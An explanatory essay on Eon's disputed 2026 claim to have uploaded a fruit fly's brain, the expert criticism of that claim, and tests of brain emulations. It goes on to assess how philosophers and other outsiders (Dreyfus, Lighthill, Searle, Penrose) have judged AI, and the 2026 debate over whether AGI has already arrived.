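Eon combined parts that other researchers had already published. The brain came from the FlyWire connectome, a map of an adult fly's brain with about 50 million synaptic connections. To simulate the brain's activity, Eon used a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and his colleagues. Shiu later joined the company. The model uses the simplest kind of spiking neuron. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the first neuron's predicted neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits the second.

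The body was NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints, based on X-ray scans of a real one. Brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds:

1. Something happens to the body. For example, virtual dust lands on its antennae, and the program activates the neurons that sense touch there.
2. Activity spreads through the model brain.
3. The program reads a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry signals from the brain towards the body, and turns their activity into commands such as "groom", "turn" or "walk forward".
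4. Separate controllers carry out the command by moving the joints. This changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

The connectome therefore helps determine what the simulated fly does, but not how its six legs move. In a real fly, much of that movement is controlled by the ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, which Eon's model lacks. Eon compared its descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it also means that something outside the emulated brain produces the lifelike steps.

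| Link between world, brain and body | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | Measurements from electron-microscope images |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others | Predictions by software |
| How a neuron responds to its inputs | A simplifying assumption |
| Which sensory neurons respond to sugar or dust | Earlier experiments on flies |
| How strongly sugar or dust activates them | Eon's choice |
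| Which descending neurons go with turning, walking or grooming | Earlier experiments on flies |
| How much their activity changes the fly's speed or direction | Eon's choice |
| How the legs move | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |

Eon acknowledged that it had chosen these settings by hand and somewhat arbitrarily. It also fed the output of a separate model of the fly's visual system into the brain, but called this activity "decorative" because it had little effect on the fly's behavior.

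Andregg wrote that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" without saying what that measured, and the technical description doesn't mention the figure. The launch text, reposted by Human Progress as *The first multi behavior brain upload*, says the earlier brain model, which had no body, predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. The 91% may therefore also come from tests of that earlier model rather than of the fly in the video.

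Even a well-defined percentage would need something to compare it with. Suppose an experimenter stimulates 100 neurons and 90 of them have no effect on feeding. A model that predicts "no effect" every time would be 90% accurate without containing any information about the brain.

### What specialists objected to

Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, told The Verge that the claim of a real uploaded animal wasn't credible. He wanted a full account of the method and a comparison with real flies on clearly defined measures, and he pointed out that "the fly does not fly". Bates knew a lot about how a fly's brain connects to its body, as he was first author of the preprint of *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, which maps the brain and nerve cord together. About 1,300 descending neurons connect the two, and Eon used only a handful of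 them.

Srinivas Turaga leads a research group at Janelia, a neuroscience institute in Virginia, and helped build the visual model that Eon used. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he says that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* reports that his laboratory had already made a virtual fly walk and fly realistically by training an artificial network on the movements of real flies.

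The newsletter article *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* makes a similar point about NeuroMechFly. The body's creators had published a video in which it behaved much like Eon's fly, even though no connectome was involved. The article suggests that someone could replace Eon's brain model with a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk forward) and get much the same video.

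Some of the criticism went too far. Eon's model included estimates of neurotransmitters and of the strengths of the connections between cells. Aran Nayebi, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Verge that the model included the connections but lacked crucial details such as these. He was right that nobody had measured the strengths directly and that the motor system was not a true upload.

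The philosopher Jonathan Birch objected to the phrase "uploaded animal" because even a perfect brain emulation omits the rest of the animal. This objection doesn't depend on the details of Eon's model, so a philosopher is as qualified to make it as a fly neuroscientist.

### Critics who want emulation to succeed

Kenneth Hayworth is president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and has long supported uploading. He also has the relevant technical knowledge. The foundation's online profile, *Kenneth Hayworth*, describes him as a senior scientist at Janelia who works on imaging larger volumes of brain tissue.

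Hayworth was also a private adviser to Eon. In comments reported in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), he says Eon ignored his most important advice, which was not to announce an uploaded fly without "damn good evidence". Robin Hanson, another of Eon's advisers, reposted the comment. Hayworth later accused the company of trying to "steal that future victory" from the researchers who might one day really upload a fly. Anders Sandberg, who also advised Eon, was more positive and said it would be exciting to see what worked and what didn't.

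The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on whole brain emulation, published the most detailed criticism from within the movement. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body model can hide the brain model's failures, because the walking controller turns even a badly timed signal from the brain into a tidy step. The environment may hide failures too, because the fly meets dust, a food trail and food one after another, and there may be only one sensible thing to do at each point. The foundation calls the movements "hard-coded", which is a little unfair because the controllers learned from real flies, but this doesn't affect the argument.

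Goldman's method of weighing testimony shows why this criticism deserves extra weight. In an invented example, a committed sceptic about uploading would reject such an announcement 90% of the time if it were false and 60% of the time if it were true, so the sceptic's rejection multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A supporter would reject it 60% of the time if it were false but only 5% of the time if it were true, so the supporter's rejection multiplies those odds by 12. A supporter's rejection will be stronger evidence whenever the supporter would have been glad to accept a true claim.

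Supporters have their own interests, however. The Carboncopies Foundation worried that exaggerated claims would reduce trust in the whole field and funding for it, and its main research project is a competition to test brain emulations. The critics had also probably read each other's comments, so their judgments weren't fully independent. But the main objection doesn't rest on their word alone, since Eon confirmed in its own description that separate controllers moved the legs.

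### Eon's reply

Andregg told The Verge that he stood by the claim, and that he and his collaborators thought the fly was "conscious in a limited sense" and could smell, see and taste. These statements are hard to reconcile with the technical description, in which vision hardly affects the fly's behaviour. They also go beyond his announcement, in which he wrote that nobody knew what the fly experienced.

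After hearing the experts' criticism, Andregg conceded that the fly wasn't a perfect replica and said that uploading comes in different levels. This is reasonable, since Sandberg and Bostrom also describe emulation at many levels of detail. But he had not mentioned levels when he announced a real uploaded animal. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that if any model built on a connectome is a partial upload, then Shiu's 2024 model was already one before Eon gave it a body, and so were many other models.

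Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that it was fair to say this was "not a full blown copy of a fly". He suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. His judgement is probably the most telling, because he knew the brain model better than any of the critics and had a financial reason to defend the claim.

He and Andregg also had reason to be proud of Shiu's model, which had shown that the brain's wiring and very simple simulated neurons are enough to predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. Andregg was right that this is encouraging for emulation, but Shiu and his colleagues had already published the result in 2024.

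### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after the announcement, a University of Washington team showed that a simulated fly's ability to walk is little evidence that a fly's brain has been uploaded. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of a worm's brain to a simulated fly's body and trained the combination to walk. They had started the project in December but hurried to finish it when Eon's video appeared. Eon had proposed a collaboration with them a year earlier, but it never happened.

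Their worm was *C. elegans*, and as in Eon's model, the number of synapses and the predicted effect of each neuron determined the connections. The whole system has three steps:

u(t) = R p(t)

h(t+1) = W(h(t), u(t))

τ(t) = D(m(t))

Here p(t) is the scaled information from 148 sensors in the fly's body, and R mixes it at random into inputs u(t) for the worm's 82 sensory neurons. W is the worm's network, which updates the activity h of all its neurons. D is an artificial neural network that converts the activity m of the worm's motor neurons into forces τ at 42 points on the fly's legs.

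The team trained only D, leaving the random mixture R and the worm's network W fixed. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and rewarded D for matching the recorded leg movements of real flies.

The result walked with joint angles and leg coordination like those of a real fly. Yet worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues concluded that the model was biologically meaningless and that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity". They thought the worm's network only supplied a varied pattern of activity, which D learned to translate into steps, and that a randomly connected network could have done the same.

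Lifelike walking is therefore weak evidence of a faithful emulation. Suppose a faithful emulation would walk like a fly 95% of the time, and an unfaithful model with a trained controller would do so 90% of the time. Seeing it walk like a fly would then multiply the odds that it is faithful by only 1.06, so an initial probability of 1% would stay at about 1%. If faithful emulations passed some harder test 95% of the time and unfaithful models passed it only 5% of the time, a pass would multiply the odds by 19 and raise the 1% to about 16%.

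### What the reviewers accepted and disputed

The journal eLife published the paper with its reviews in August 2026. The editors called the work "valuable" and the evidence for its basic claim "solid". All three reviewers accepted that a trained model can produce the right movements without working like the animal it imitates.

They were less satisfied with the rest of the argument. One pointed out that the team claimed a random network would work as well as the worm's connectome, but never tested a random or shuffled one. Another doubted that the model was meaningless, because worms and flies both move rhythmically, and the training may have exploited a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. If so, the method might not work for behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. These are good objections to the explanation of why the sphinx walks, but they don't undermine its use as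 a warning.

The sphinx also doesn't copy Eon's method, which was hard to copy because Eon had published no paper or code. The Transmitter reported that Eon had used deep reinforcement learning to join its parts, but Eon described choosing the connections by hand and using controllers trained by imitation. But both models have a trained component between the brain and the legs, and a viewer can't tell how much of the walking that component produces.

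According to one of the reviewers, the same criticism applies to much academic work that Brunton and colleagues had not criticized. A month before Eon's announcement, *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) described a controller built from the fly's connectome and trained to move a simulated body. The controller performed stably on a range of tasks. Jin, Zhu and colleagues did not call it an upload, but stable walking alone wouldn't show that it works as a fly's brain does either.

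Brunton and colleagues knew that their model was nonsense because they had put a worm's brain in it. The third reviewer asked how they could have found out whether the model was any good if they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly.

### Tests for an emulation

The critics suggested several answers, and the Carboncopies Foundation proposed the general principle that an emulation succeeds only if its internal activity corresponds to the animal's, whereas a maze-solving program only has to solve the maze. The tests below combine proposals from the foundation, the eLife paper and its reviewers, and earlier work on emulation. The last column is an inference from the skills each test requires.

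| Test | What failure would show | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Run the builders' code and compare the results | Others can't reproduce the demonstration | Simulation programmers |
| Replace the connectome with a shuffled one, a random network or a short script | If the behaviour stays the same, it didn't depend on the wiring | Computational modellers |
| Compare the model with real flies in situations its builders did not prepare for | The behaviour is a set of prepared routines | Researchers on fly behaviour, with statisticians |
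| Compare activity inside the model with recordings from flies | The model does the right things in the wrong way | Neuroscientists who record from fly neurons |
| Change the same neurons in the model and in living flies | The model fits old data but predicts nothing new | Experimental fly neuroscientists |
| Train a fly, scan its brain and look for the memory in the model | It is a generic model of the species | Learning and connectome researchers |

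The second test is the easiest because it requires no new biology, but each replacement tests something different. If Eon's fly stopped grooming when someone shuffled its connectome, that would show that the wiring carries signals about dust to the right neurons. But the fly would still groom if the short script replaced the connectome, so the video would still not show that the other 100,000 or so neurons were doing anything like what they do in a fly.

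A model is less likely to match recordings of internal activity by accident. A fly keeps track of its heading with a patch of activity that moves round a ring of neurons as it turns. Critics asked whether Eon's model did this, and the announcement contained no answer. Specialists can now compare particular circuits with recordings, but they can't yet check the whole brain because nobody has recorded every neuron in a walking fly. They also haven't agreed how close the match must be. Eon promised its own framework for describing the fidelity of emulations and said it would ask for comments.

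The memory test comes closest to what most people mean by uploading, and Eon's fly would certainly fail it. The fly can't learn, and its parts come from several animals, so it couldn't have any particular fly's memories.

Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* reports that Nature published a connectome of a fly's entire nervous system on 8 June 2026, after Eon's claim. Future builders can use it to trace signals from the brain into the nerve cord, which Eon had to replace with a trained controller. They will still need to match thousands of sensory and motor neurons to the right sensors and muscles, and to find out how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs. Andregg himself, quoted by Mindplex, called the modelling of neurons the biggest uncertainty on the way to a human emulation.

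## How well have philosophers, mathematicians and other outsiders judged artificial intelligence?

Fly researchers were the best-informed critics of Eon's fly, but many of the best-known critics of AI came from philosophy, mathematics and physics. Some of their judgements are old enough to check against what happened later.

### Dreyfus and the alchemists

In the mid-1960s the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate its AI research. According to Brey (2001), RAND found him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists who had distilled mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

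Dreyfus began by comparing promises with results. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. By 1965 the chess program that Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. The cyberneticist W. R. Ashby praised a geometry program for a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found that the proof went back to Pappus, around AD 300. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and programs still could not use context to choose the right word.

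Dreyfus saw the same pattern of early success with easy cases, then unexpected difficulty, in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Much of his evidence came from insiders' published work, which an outsider could read. Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, called the outlook for high-quality machine translation "grim", and Newell admitted that most of the problems in organising his programs were still at least partly unsolved.

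To explain the pattern, Dreyfus argued that people process information in three ways that digital computers cannot. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece, because cues at the edge of awareness draw attention to it. People can also tell what is essential to a problem before they start searching for a solution. And they tolerate ambiguity, making a word only as precise as the situation requires. Dreyfus thought a program would have to settle every meaning first, which is circular when each meaning depends on the others. For example, whether a chess piece is in danger depends partly on which other pieces are in danger.

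He used these three abilities to divide intelligent activity into four areas. The last column of the table adds what happened later.

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict on digital computers | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation, mazes | Can do it | Correct |
| Non-formal | Ordinary language, riddles, distorted patterns | Cannot do it | Neural networks on digital computers now do much of it |
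| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, checkers, simple logic | Can do it | Correct |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, difficult proofs | Can do only a little of it | Computers beat the world's best players at chess and Go |

### Papert's reply and a game of chess

Seymour Papert was a mathematician who worked on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy. In a draft MIT memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of incompetence. He wrote that Dreyfus's facts were "almost always wrong" and that Dreyfus had declared programs impossible that a beginner could write.

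Among the insults in his memo, Papert usefully separated three claims that Dreyfus had conflated: that there is some limit to what digital computers can do, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit lay close to what programs could already do. The third claim does not follow from the first two. When one method failed, Dreyfus tended to conclude that every method would fail, and he never asked what a computer a million times larger might do.

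Papert illustrated this with chess and checkers. A player has about 30 legal moves in a typical chess position and about 7 in checkers. Looking six moves ahead means considering 30^6 (729 million) sequences in chess and 7^6 (about 118,000) in checkers, so chess is about 6,000 times harder by this measure. Faster computers and better ways of discarding bad moves can reduce that difference, so it gives no reason to put the two games in separate categories.

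Papert also pointed out that Dreyfus held machines to a superhuman standard. Dreyfus had argued that a computer betting on horses would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person because it would have to ignore some possibly relevant facts, such as whether a jockey had just quarrelled with the horse's owner. But any human gambler ignores some facts too.

Papert was less convincing when he denied that AI had stagnated. He compared it to aviation, where pioneers built whole aeroplanes but later engineers worked on separate technical problems. An amateur, he argued, might mistake a maturing field for a stalled one. Amateurs can make that mistake, but language and vision did remain very difficult for decades. Papert also wrote that AI's leaders could more easily be accused of understating their achievements than of exaggerating them. Yet Simon had predicted that a computer would be chess champion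 within ten years, and that deadline had passed unmet two months earlier.

Papert had also arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus lost badly. A computing newsletter printed the game alongside his report's claim that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that the claim had been a statement of fact, not a prediction.

He was right about that sentence, which described the programs of 1965. But the same report also said that digital computers could handle games like chess only to a small extent and that "the boundary is near". The game was evidence against those claims, and IBM's Deep Blue, a digital computer that relied heavily on search, refuted them in 1997 by beating the world champion. That win came thirty years later than Simon had forecast.

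Dreyfus was right about how far the methods of his day would go. He saw that many other problems depended on recognising patterns, and he quoted with approval the mathematician Claude Shannon, who suspected that this would take a different type of computer, one whose components did not each have a simple, describable function. Neural networks resemble what Shannon described, except that they run on ordinary digital machines. In a later essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus contrasted a school of AI based on logic and problem solving with one based on statistics and learning, and the second produced most of the later successes. In the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) reviewed the four fields that Dreyfus had called stagnant and judged that neural networks outperform people in all but problem solving. Even if this overrates the networks, translation at an ordinary human level would be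 enough to show that Dreyfus had put the boundary in the wrong place.

### Lighthill's report to a funding council

James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, had more influence on AI funding than Dreyfus did. Britain's Science Research Council wanted a view from outside the field, and in 1973 it published his report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*.

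Lighthill sorted the research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines for industry, and C was the use of computers to study the nervous system. B stood for both "building robots" and a "bridge" between A and C. He saw value in A and C, though he thought both had progressed more slowly than people had hoped. He considered B a failure, and without it there would be little reason to treat AI as a single subject.

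Lighthill attributed the programs' failures mainly to the combinatorial explosion, meaning that the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially as a problem gets bigger. A program that can plan how to stack five toy blocks may therefore be unable to plan tasks in a kitchen. He thought that the programs that had coped did so largely because people had supplied knowledge of the particular problem.

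John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied in a 1974 review that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main aim, which was to understand problem solving itself, whether or not the result was useful or resembled a brain. A critic who first set aside the engineering and the biology would naturally see little point in the rest. McCarthy did admit that too many AI papers announced that a computer had done something new without identifying the mechanism that made it possible.

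Donald Michie, who led robot research in Edinburgh, debated Lighthill on television in 1973. His group's robot, Freddy, could pick out the parts of a toy car from a heap and assemble them. Michie defended such robots as experimental equipment for testing whether theories of seeing, planning and gripping work together. He had the most to lose, because his laboratory depended on public money.

Lighthill was an outsider with no laboratory of his own to protect, which helped him judge whether results had matched promises, and that judgment was much of what the council needed. He also accurately described the chess programs of his time when he wrote that the best ones played like experienced amateurs at a county club.

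Lighthill's distance from the field was a disadvantage when he judged what AI could achieve. AI researchers already knew about the combinatorial explosion, and Newell, Shaw and Simon had been designing rules of thumb to contain it since the 1950s. The important question was whether a program could find such shortcuts for itself. AlphaGo Zero later did so by learning Go from games against itself. As Wollowski notes, it uses pattern recognition to evaluate positions, so it can ignore most possible moves. Lighthill had no good evidence that programs couldn't do this, but British support for AI fell sharply after his report and did not recover until the 1980s.

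### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program isn't enough for a computer to understand language, however well it performs. In his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, he imagines sitting in a room with a rule book in English for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program does only what he does, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

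He later set the argument out in steps:

1. Programs are purely formal, which means that they operate on symbols by shape alone.
2. Minds have contents, which means that thoughts are about something.
3. Manipulating symbols by shape is not enough to give them meaning.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

Searle aimed his Chinese room argument at what he called "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. His story assumes that the room's answers are perfect, so it can't imply that a computer will fail to translate a novel or pass a medical exam. Computers are equally likely to do these things whether or not Searle is right, so Goldman's ratio is 1, and a new AI ability doesn't change the odds that he is right.

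The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and would still not understand Chinese. His critics then say that one brain would be running two systems, and that the English speaker would not necessarily know what the other one understood. Much of the dispute is about the third step, which the story illustrates but does not prove.

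In another reply, the program simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, as a whole brain emulation would. Searle responded by imagining a man opening and closing water pipes arranged like those neurons, and said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. But he also wrote that brains are machines, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think. His argument therefore concerns the last part of the claim about emulating a human brain, whether the copy would be the same mind, and not whether the copy could be built.

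### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Roger Penrose, a mathematician and physicist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on black holes, claims that there is something computers can't do. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Let F be a consistent set of axioms and rules that a computer can apply, strong enough for basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a true sentence, G(F), that F can't prove. In effect, G(F) means "F cannot prove this sentence".

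Penrose's argument, somewhat simplified, is:

1. Suppose that F captures everything mathematicians can, in principle, see to be true.
2. Mathematicians can see that F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths.
3. A sound system is consistent, so they can also see that G(F) is true.
4. F cannot prove G(F), so it did not capture everything after all.

Roger Penrose concluded that mathematical understanding is not a computation, and that the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff looked for this physics in quantum effects inside microtubules, which are protein tubes in cells.

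Penrose's claim is about what is possible in principle, and it goes further than Searle's. Searle allows that a simulated brain could behave just like a real one, while Penrose implies that a computer could not reproduce everything a brain does. If Penrose is right, the physical Church–Turing thesis, which is the starting point of Sandberg and Bostrom's argument for emulation, is false. But he does not name a practical task that computers will fail at, so his claim is hard to test by watching them improve.

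The main objection is to the second step. Gödel's proof shows that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and a computer can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G(F) is true, mathematicians would have to know that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960, in reply to an earlier argument of this kind, that a system describing a human mind would probably be too complicated for anyone to check. Alan Turing had already noted that such theorems do not apply to machines that sometimes make mistakes, and mathematicians make mistakes too. Penrose revised his argument in 1994, but the philosopher David Chalmers replied that assuming we know our own reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction whether or not we are computers.

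The physicist Max Tegmark also challenged the physics in Penrose's theory. In 2000 he calculated that the quantum states would collapse within about 10^-13 seconds, while neurons take a thousandth of a second or more to do anything. Hameroff and others disputed his figures. The theory depends on logic, quantum physics and cell biology, and Penrose's Nobel Prize in physics is little evidence that he is right about the logic or the biology.

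### Scoring the philosophers

Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed both Dreyfus and Searle in a 2014 paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They considered Dreyfus an intelligent outsider with no particular knowledge of AI, which made his accuracy more impressive to them. They credited him with predicting that the optimism of 1965 would fade and with seeing how much trouble ambiguity would cause. He did this partly by looking at how earlier hopes in the field had turned out. By contrast, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, who were as well qualified as anyone, had expected significant progress from one summer's work.

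Dreyfus deserves the praise for his claims about the programs of his day, but not for his claim about the limits of digital computers. Repeated disappointments are good evidence that the next hope will be disappointed too, but they don't show that the goal is impossible.

The 2014 paper found little in Searle's argument that could count as a prediction, so it looked for a testable point. One of Searle's targets was a program that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. The symbol "restaurant" meant something to the programmer, but to the program it was only a label connected to other labels. On this reading, Searle was warning that symbolic programs understood less than their programmers thought, and the later troubles of symbolic AI support that warning. The reading is useful, but Searle himself meant the argument to apply to any program, however well it worked.

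Two famous cases aren't enough to show that philosophers judge AI better than computer scientists do. People remember Dreyfus partly because some of his warnings came true, and they have forgotten most of the philosophers whose warnings were less accurate.

### Is the dispute about AGI technical at all?

Dreyfus, Lighthill and Penrose were all arguing about machines. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, maintain that disagreements about AGI are mostly about something else. They study government at Georgetown University, and they distinguish "transformationalists", who think AI development will profoundly change society, from "skeptics", who doubt it. Both camps answer three questions, often without saying so:

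- Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could we recognise it?
- How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology?
- Will innovation speed up, stay steady or stagnate?

For the last question, Fisher and Severini compare the growth of innovations with the growth of bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold other progress back. Progress accelerates if innovations grow faster and stalls if bottlenecks do. According to economists they cite, research productivity may be halving about every 13 years because new ideas keep getting harder to find.

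The long quarrel between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis supports their view that data alone won't settle this. Kurzweil sees exponential growth where Modis sees an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off:

L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here K is the ceiling, r the growth rate and m the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the S-curve is almost the same as the exponential K·e^(r(t − m)). When the S-curve has reached 5% of its ceiling, the exponential is only about 5% higher, and noise in real data could easily hide that gap. Two people can therefore fit the same points equally well and disagree completely about the future because they believe different things about the ceiling.

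Fisher and Severini conclude that philosophers of history, science and technology, epistemologists and political theorists should play a larger part in the debate. Their own department employs political theorists, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but they also blame academics for dismissing long-range questions and leaving them to the technology industry. They wrongly present Searle as arguing that non-biological intelligence is impossible, when he explicitly allowed for artificial machines that think.

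They also go too far in saying that none of the three questions can be settled scientifically. Modis once used an S-curve to predict that internet use would level off at about 72% of the population, and they point out that it has reached about 92% in the United States. People can score forecasts like this one, even if they can't prove a theory of history. Engineers and economists can also study what could cause a ceiling on AI progress, such as a shortage of chips or training data.

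Engineers also reply that much of the argument is now about measured abilities. A philosopher of history can't tell whether a model solved a test problem or repeated an answer from its training data. Fisher and Severini accept part of this. They write that disputes about whether current systems can keep scaling up are highly technical, and that the public is justified in deferring to experts on them.

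But AI engineers may not know enough to interpret the scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" mostly without referring to psychometrics, the science of mental testing, which already had a definition of it. Psychologists infer a general factor in people because those who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. It takes specialists in measurement to judge whether a similar pattern among AI models would mean the same thing. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that rising benchmark scores don't show that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence, because the available benchmarks don't test for all of them. These problems are a reason to consult more kinds of experts, though psychometricians are probably needed more urgently than political theorists.

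### The 2026 claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego claimed that current large language models are AGI by reasonable standards, in an invited Nature comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher, Mikhail Belkin works on machine learning, Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks works on data science, philosophy and policy.

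Their argument, as Erika Johnson summarised it for the university, starts with what general intelligence does not require. No person is perfect, can do every cognitive task, or has superhuman abilities, so it would be unfair to demand these of a machine. A machine also needn't work like a brain. What matters is breadth across subjects such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with strong performance in each. They then describe three levels of evidence:

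| Level | What it requires | Do current models reach it, according to the comment? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not required, since few people reach it |

For the first level, Johnson mentions a study from the same university in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans.

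The four had followed Ballantyne's advice to work with people from other fields when a question spans several. Their agreement counts for more than agreement among four machine-learning researchers would. But they reached it after a year of discussion, so it was not four independent judgements. The team also had no specialist in mental testing, although its argument depended on what test results mean.

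In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus disputed the evidence that AGI has arrived. They are a computer scientist, a researcher on human behaviour and a cognitive scientist, so their disciplines overlap with those of the team they criticise. They argued that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that high benchmark scores, which companies can train for, do not establish this. In one experiment they cite, language models often rated the reliability of news sources much as people did, but gave confident verdicts where people withheld judgement because the evidence was thin.

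Some of this evidence will soon be out of date. The critics wrote that models struggle with long tasks and depend on human help, but testers will have to check this again for each new generation of models. The critics also mentioned that models had found correct proofs for some open mathematical problems, but argued that these mostly came from recombining known techniques. Mathematicians do a lot of this too, so the critics need to explain more clearly what would count as more than recombination.

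Other critics accepted the systems' performance but questioned whether it shows intelligence. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous discussion among philosophers, Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible input, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He thinks that when a person gives a good answer, it is reasonable to also take into account that it came from a human brain.

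This shows that intelligence can't be defined as giving the right answers. It is less clear that it weakens the evidence about actual models. With 30 possible characters, there are about 10^148 different messages of 100 characters, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No real system can store an answer to each, so one that answers well must use a method that needs less storage. Maudlin replied that language models prove an unintelligent system can answer well without being so large, but that assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

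Vannacci (2026) made a similar objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature. He argued that language models are known to work by predicting the next token (a word or part of one), and that this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. Establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. But no machine could meet this standard, because everything a machine does results from its mechanism. If neuroscientists explained all human behaviour in terms of neurons, the same reasoning would imply that people are not intelligent either. Knowing the training method also doesn't explain how the models' abilities emerged, and Bergen told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of this.

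*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traced the claim to functionalism, which has influenced thinking about AI since Turing's time. Whether functionalism is true matters if "intelligence" includes thought or understanding. If AGI means only the ability to do the tasks, a person can reject functionalism and still agree that AGI has arrived, just as Searle could have admitted that the room's Chinese was excellent.

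The philosopher Daniel Story noticed in the Daily Nous discussion that the comment seemed to use two standards. It began by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. When critics pointed out that some of these involve controlling a body, the four replied that requiring a body was biased towards humans, and gave the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. But they had chosen the human standard themselves, a problem that a reader can see without technical training.

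*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophical paper from the same week, doubts that general intelligence is a single capacity, and describes it as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments. It expects AI to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. If so, a gold medal in mathematics is much weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's, and researchers have to test each ability separately. In medical studies cited by Quattrociocchi and colleagues, models stayed accurate even when important inputs were missing, but became unstable after small changes to the questions. To design such a test, researchers have to know which information a doctor would need and how a model might get the right answer without it.

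## Do forecasts of AGI depend on which experts are asked?

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive rely on judgement, and experts' answers range from "already" to the next century. Some of that range comes from real disagreement about AI, but much of it depends on who is asked and which question they get.

### A misread column

According to Armstrong and Sotala, experts and non-experts made similar predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. In 2012 they analysed 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered from six decades of literature. They reduced each of the 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI to a single year, then compared the two groups. Both groups most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away, and both groups' dates resembled those in earlier predictions that had already failed.

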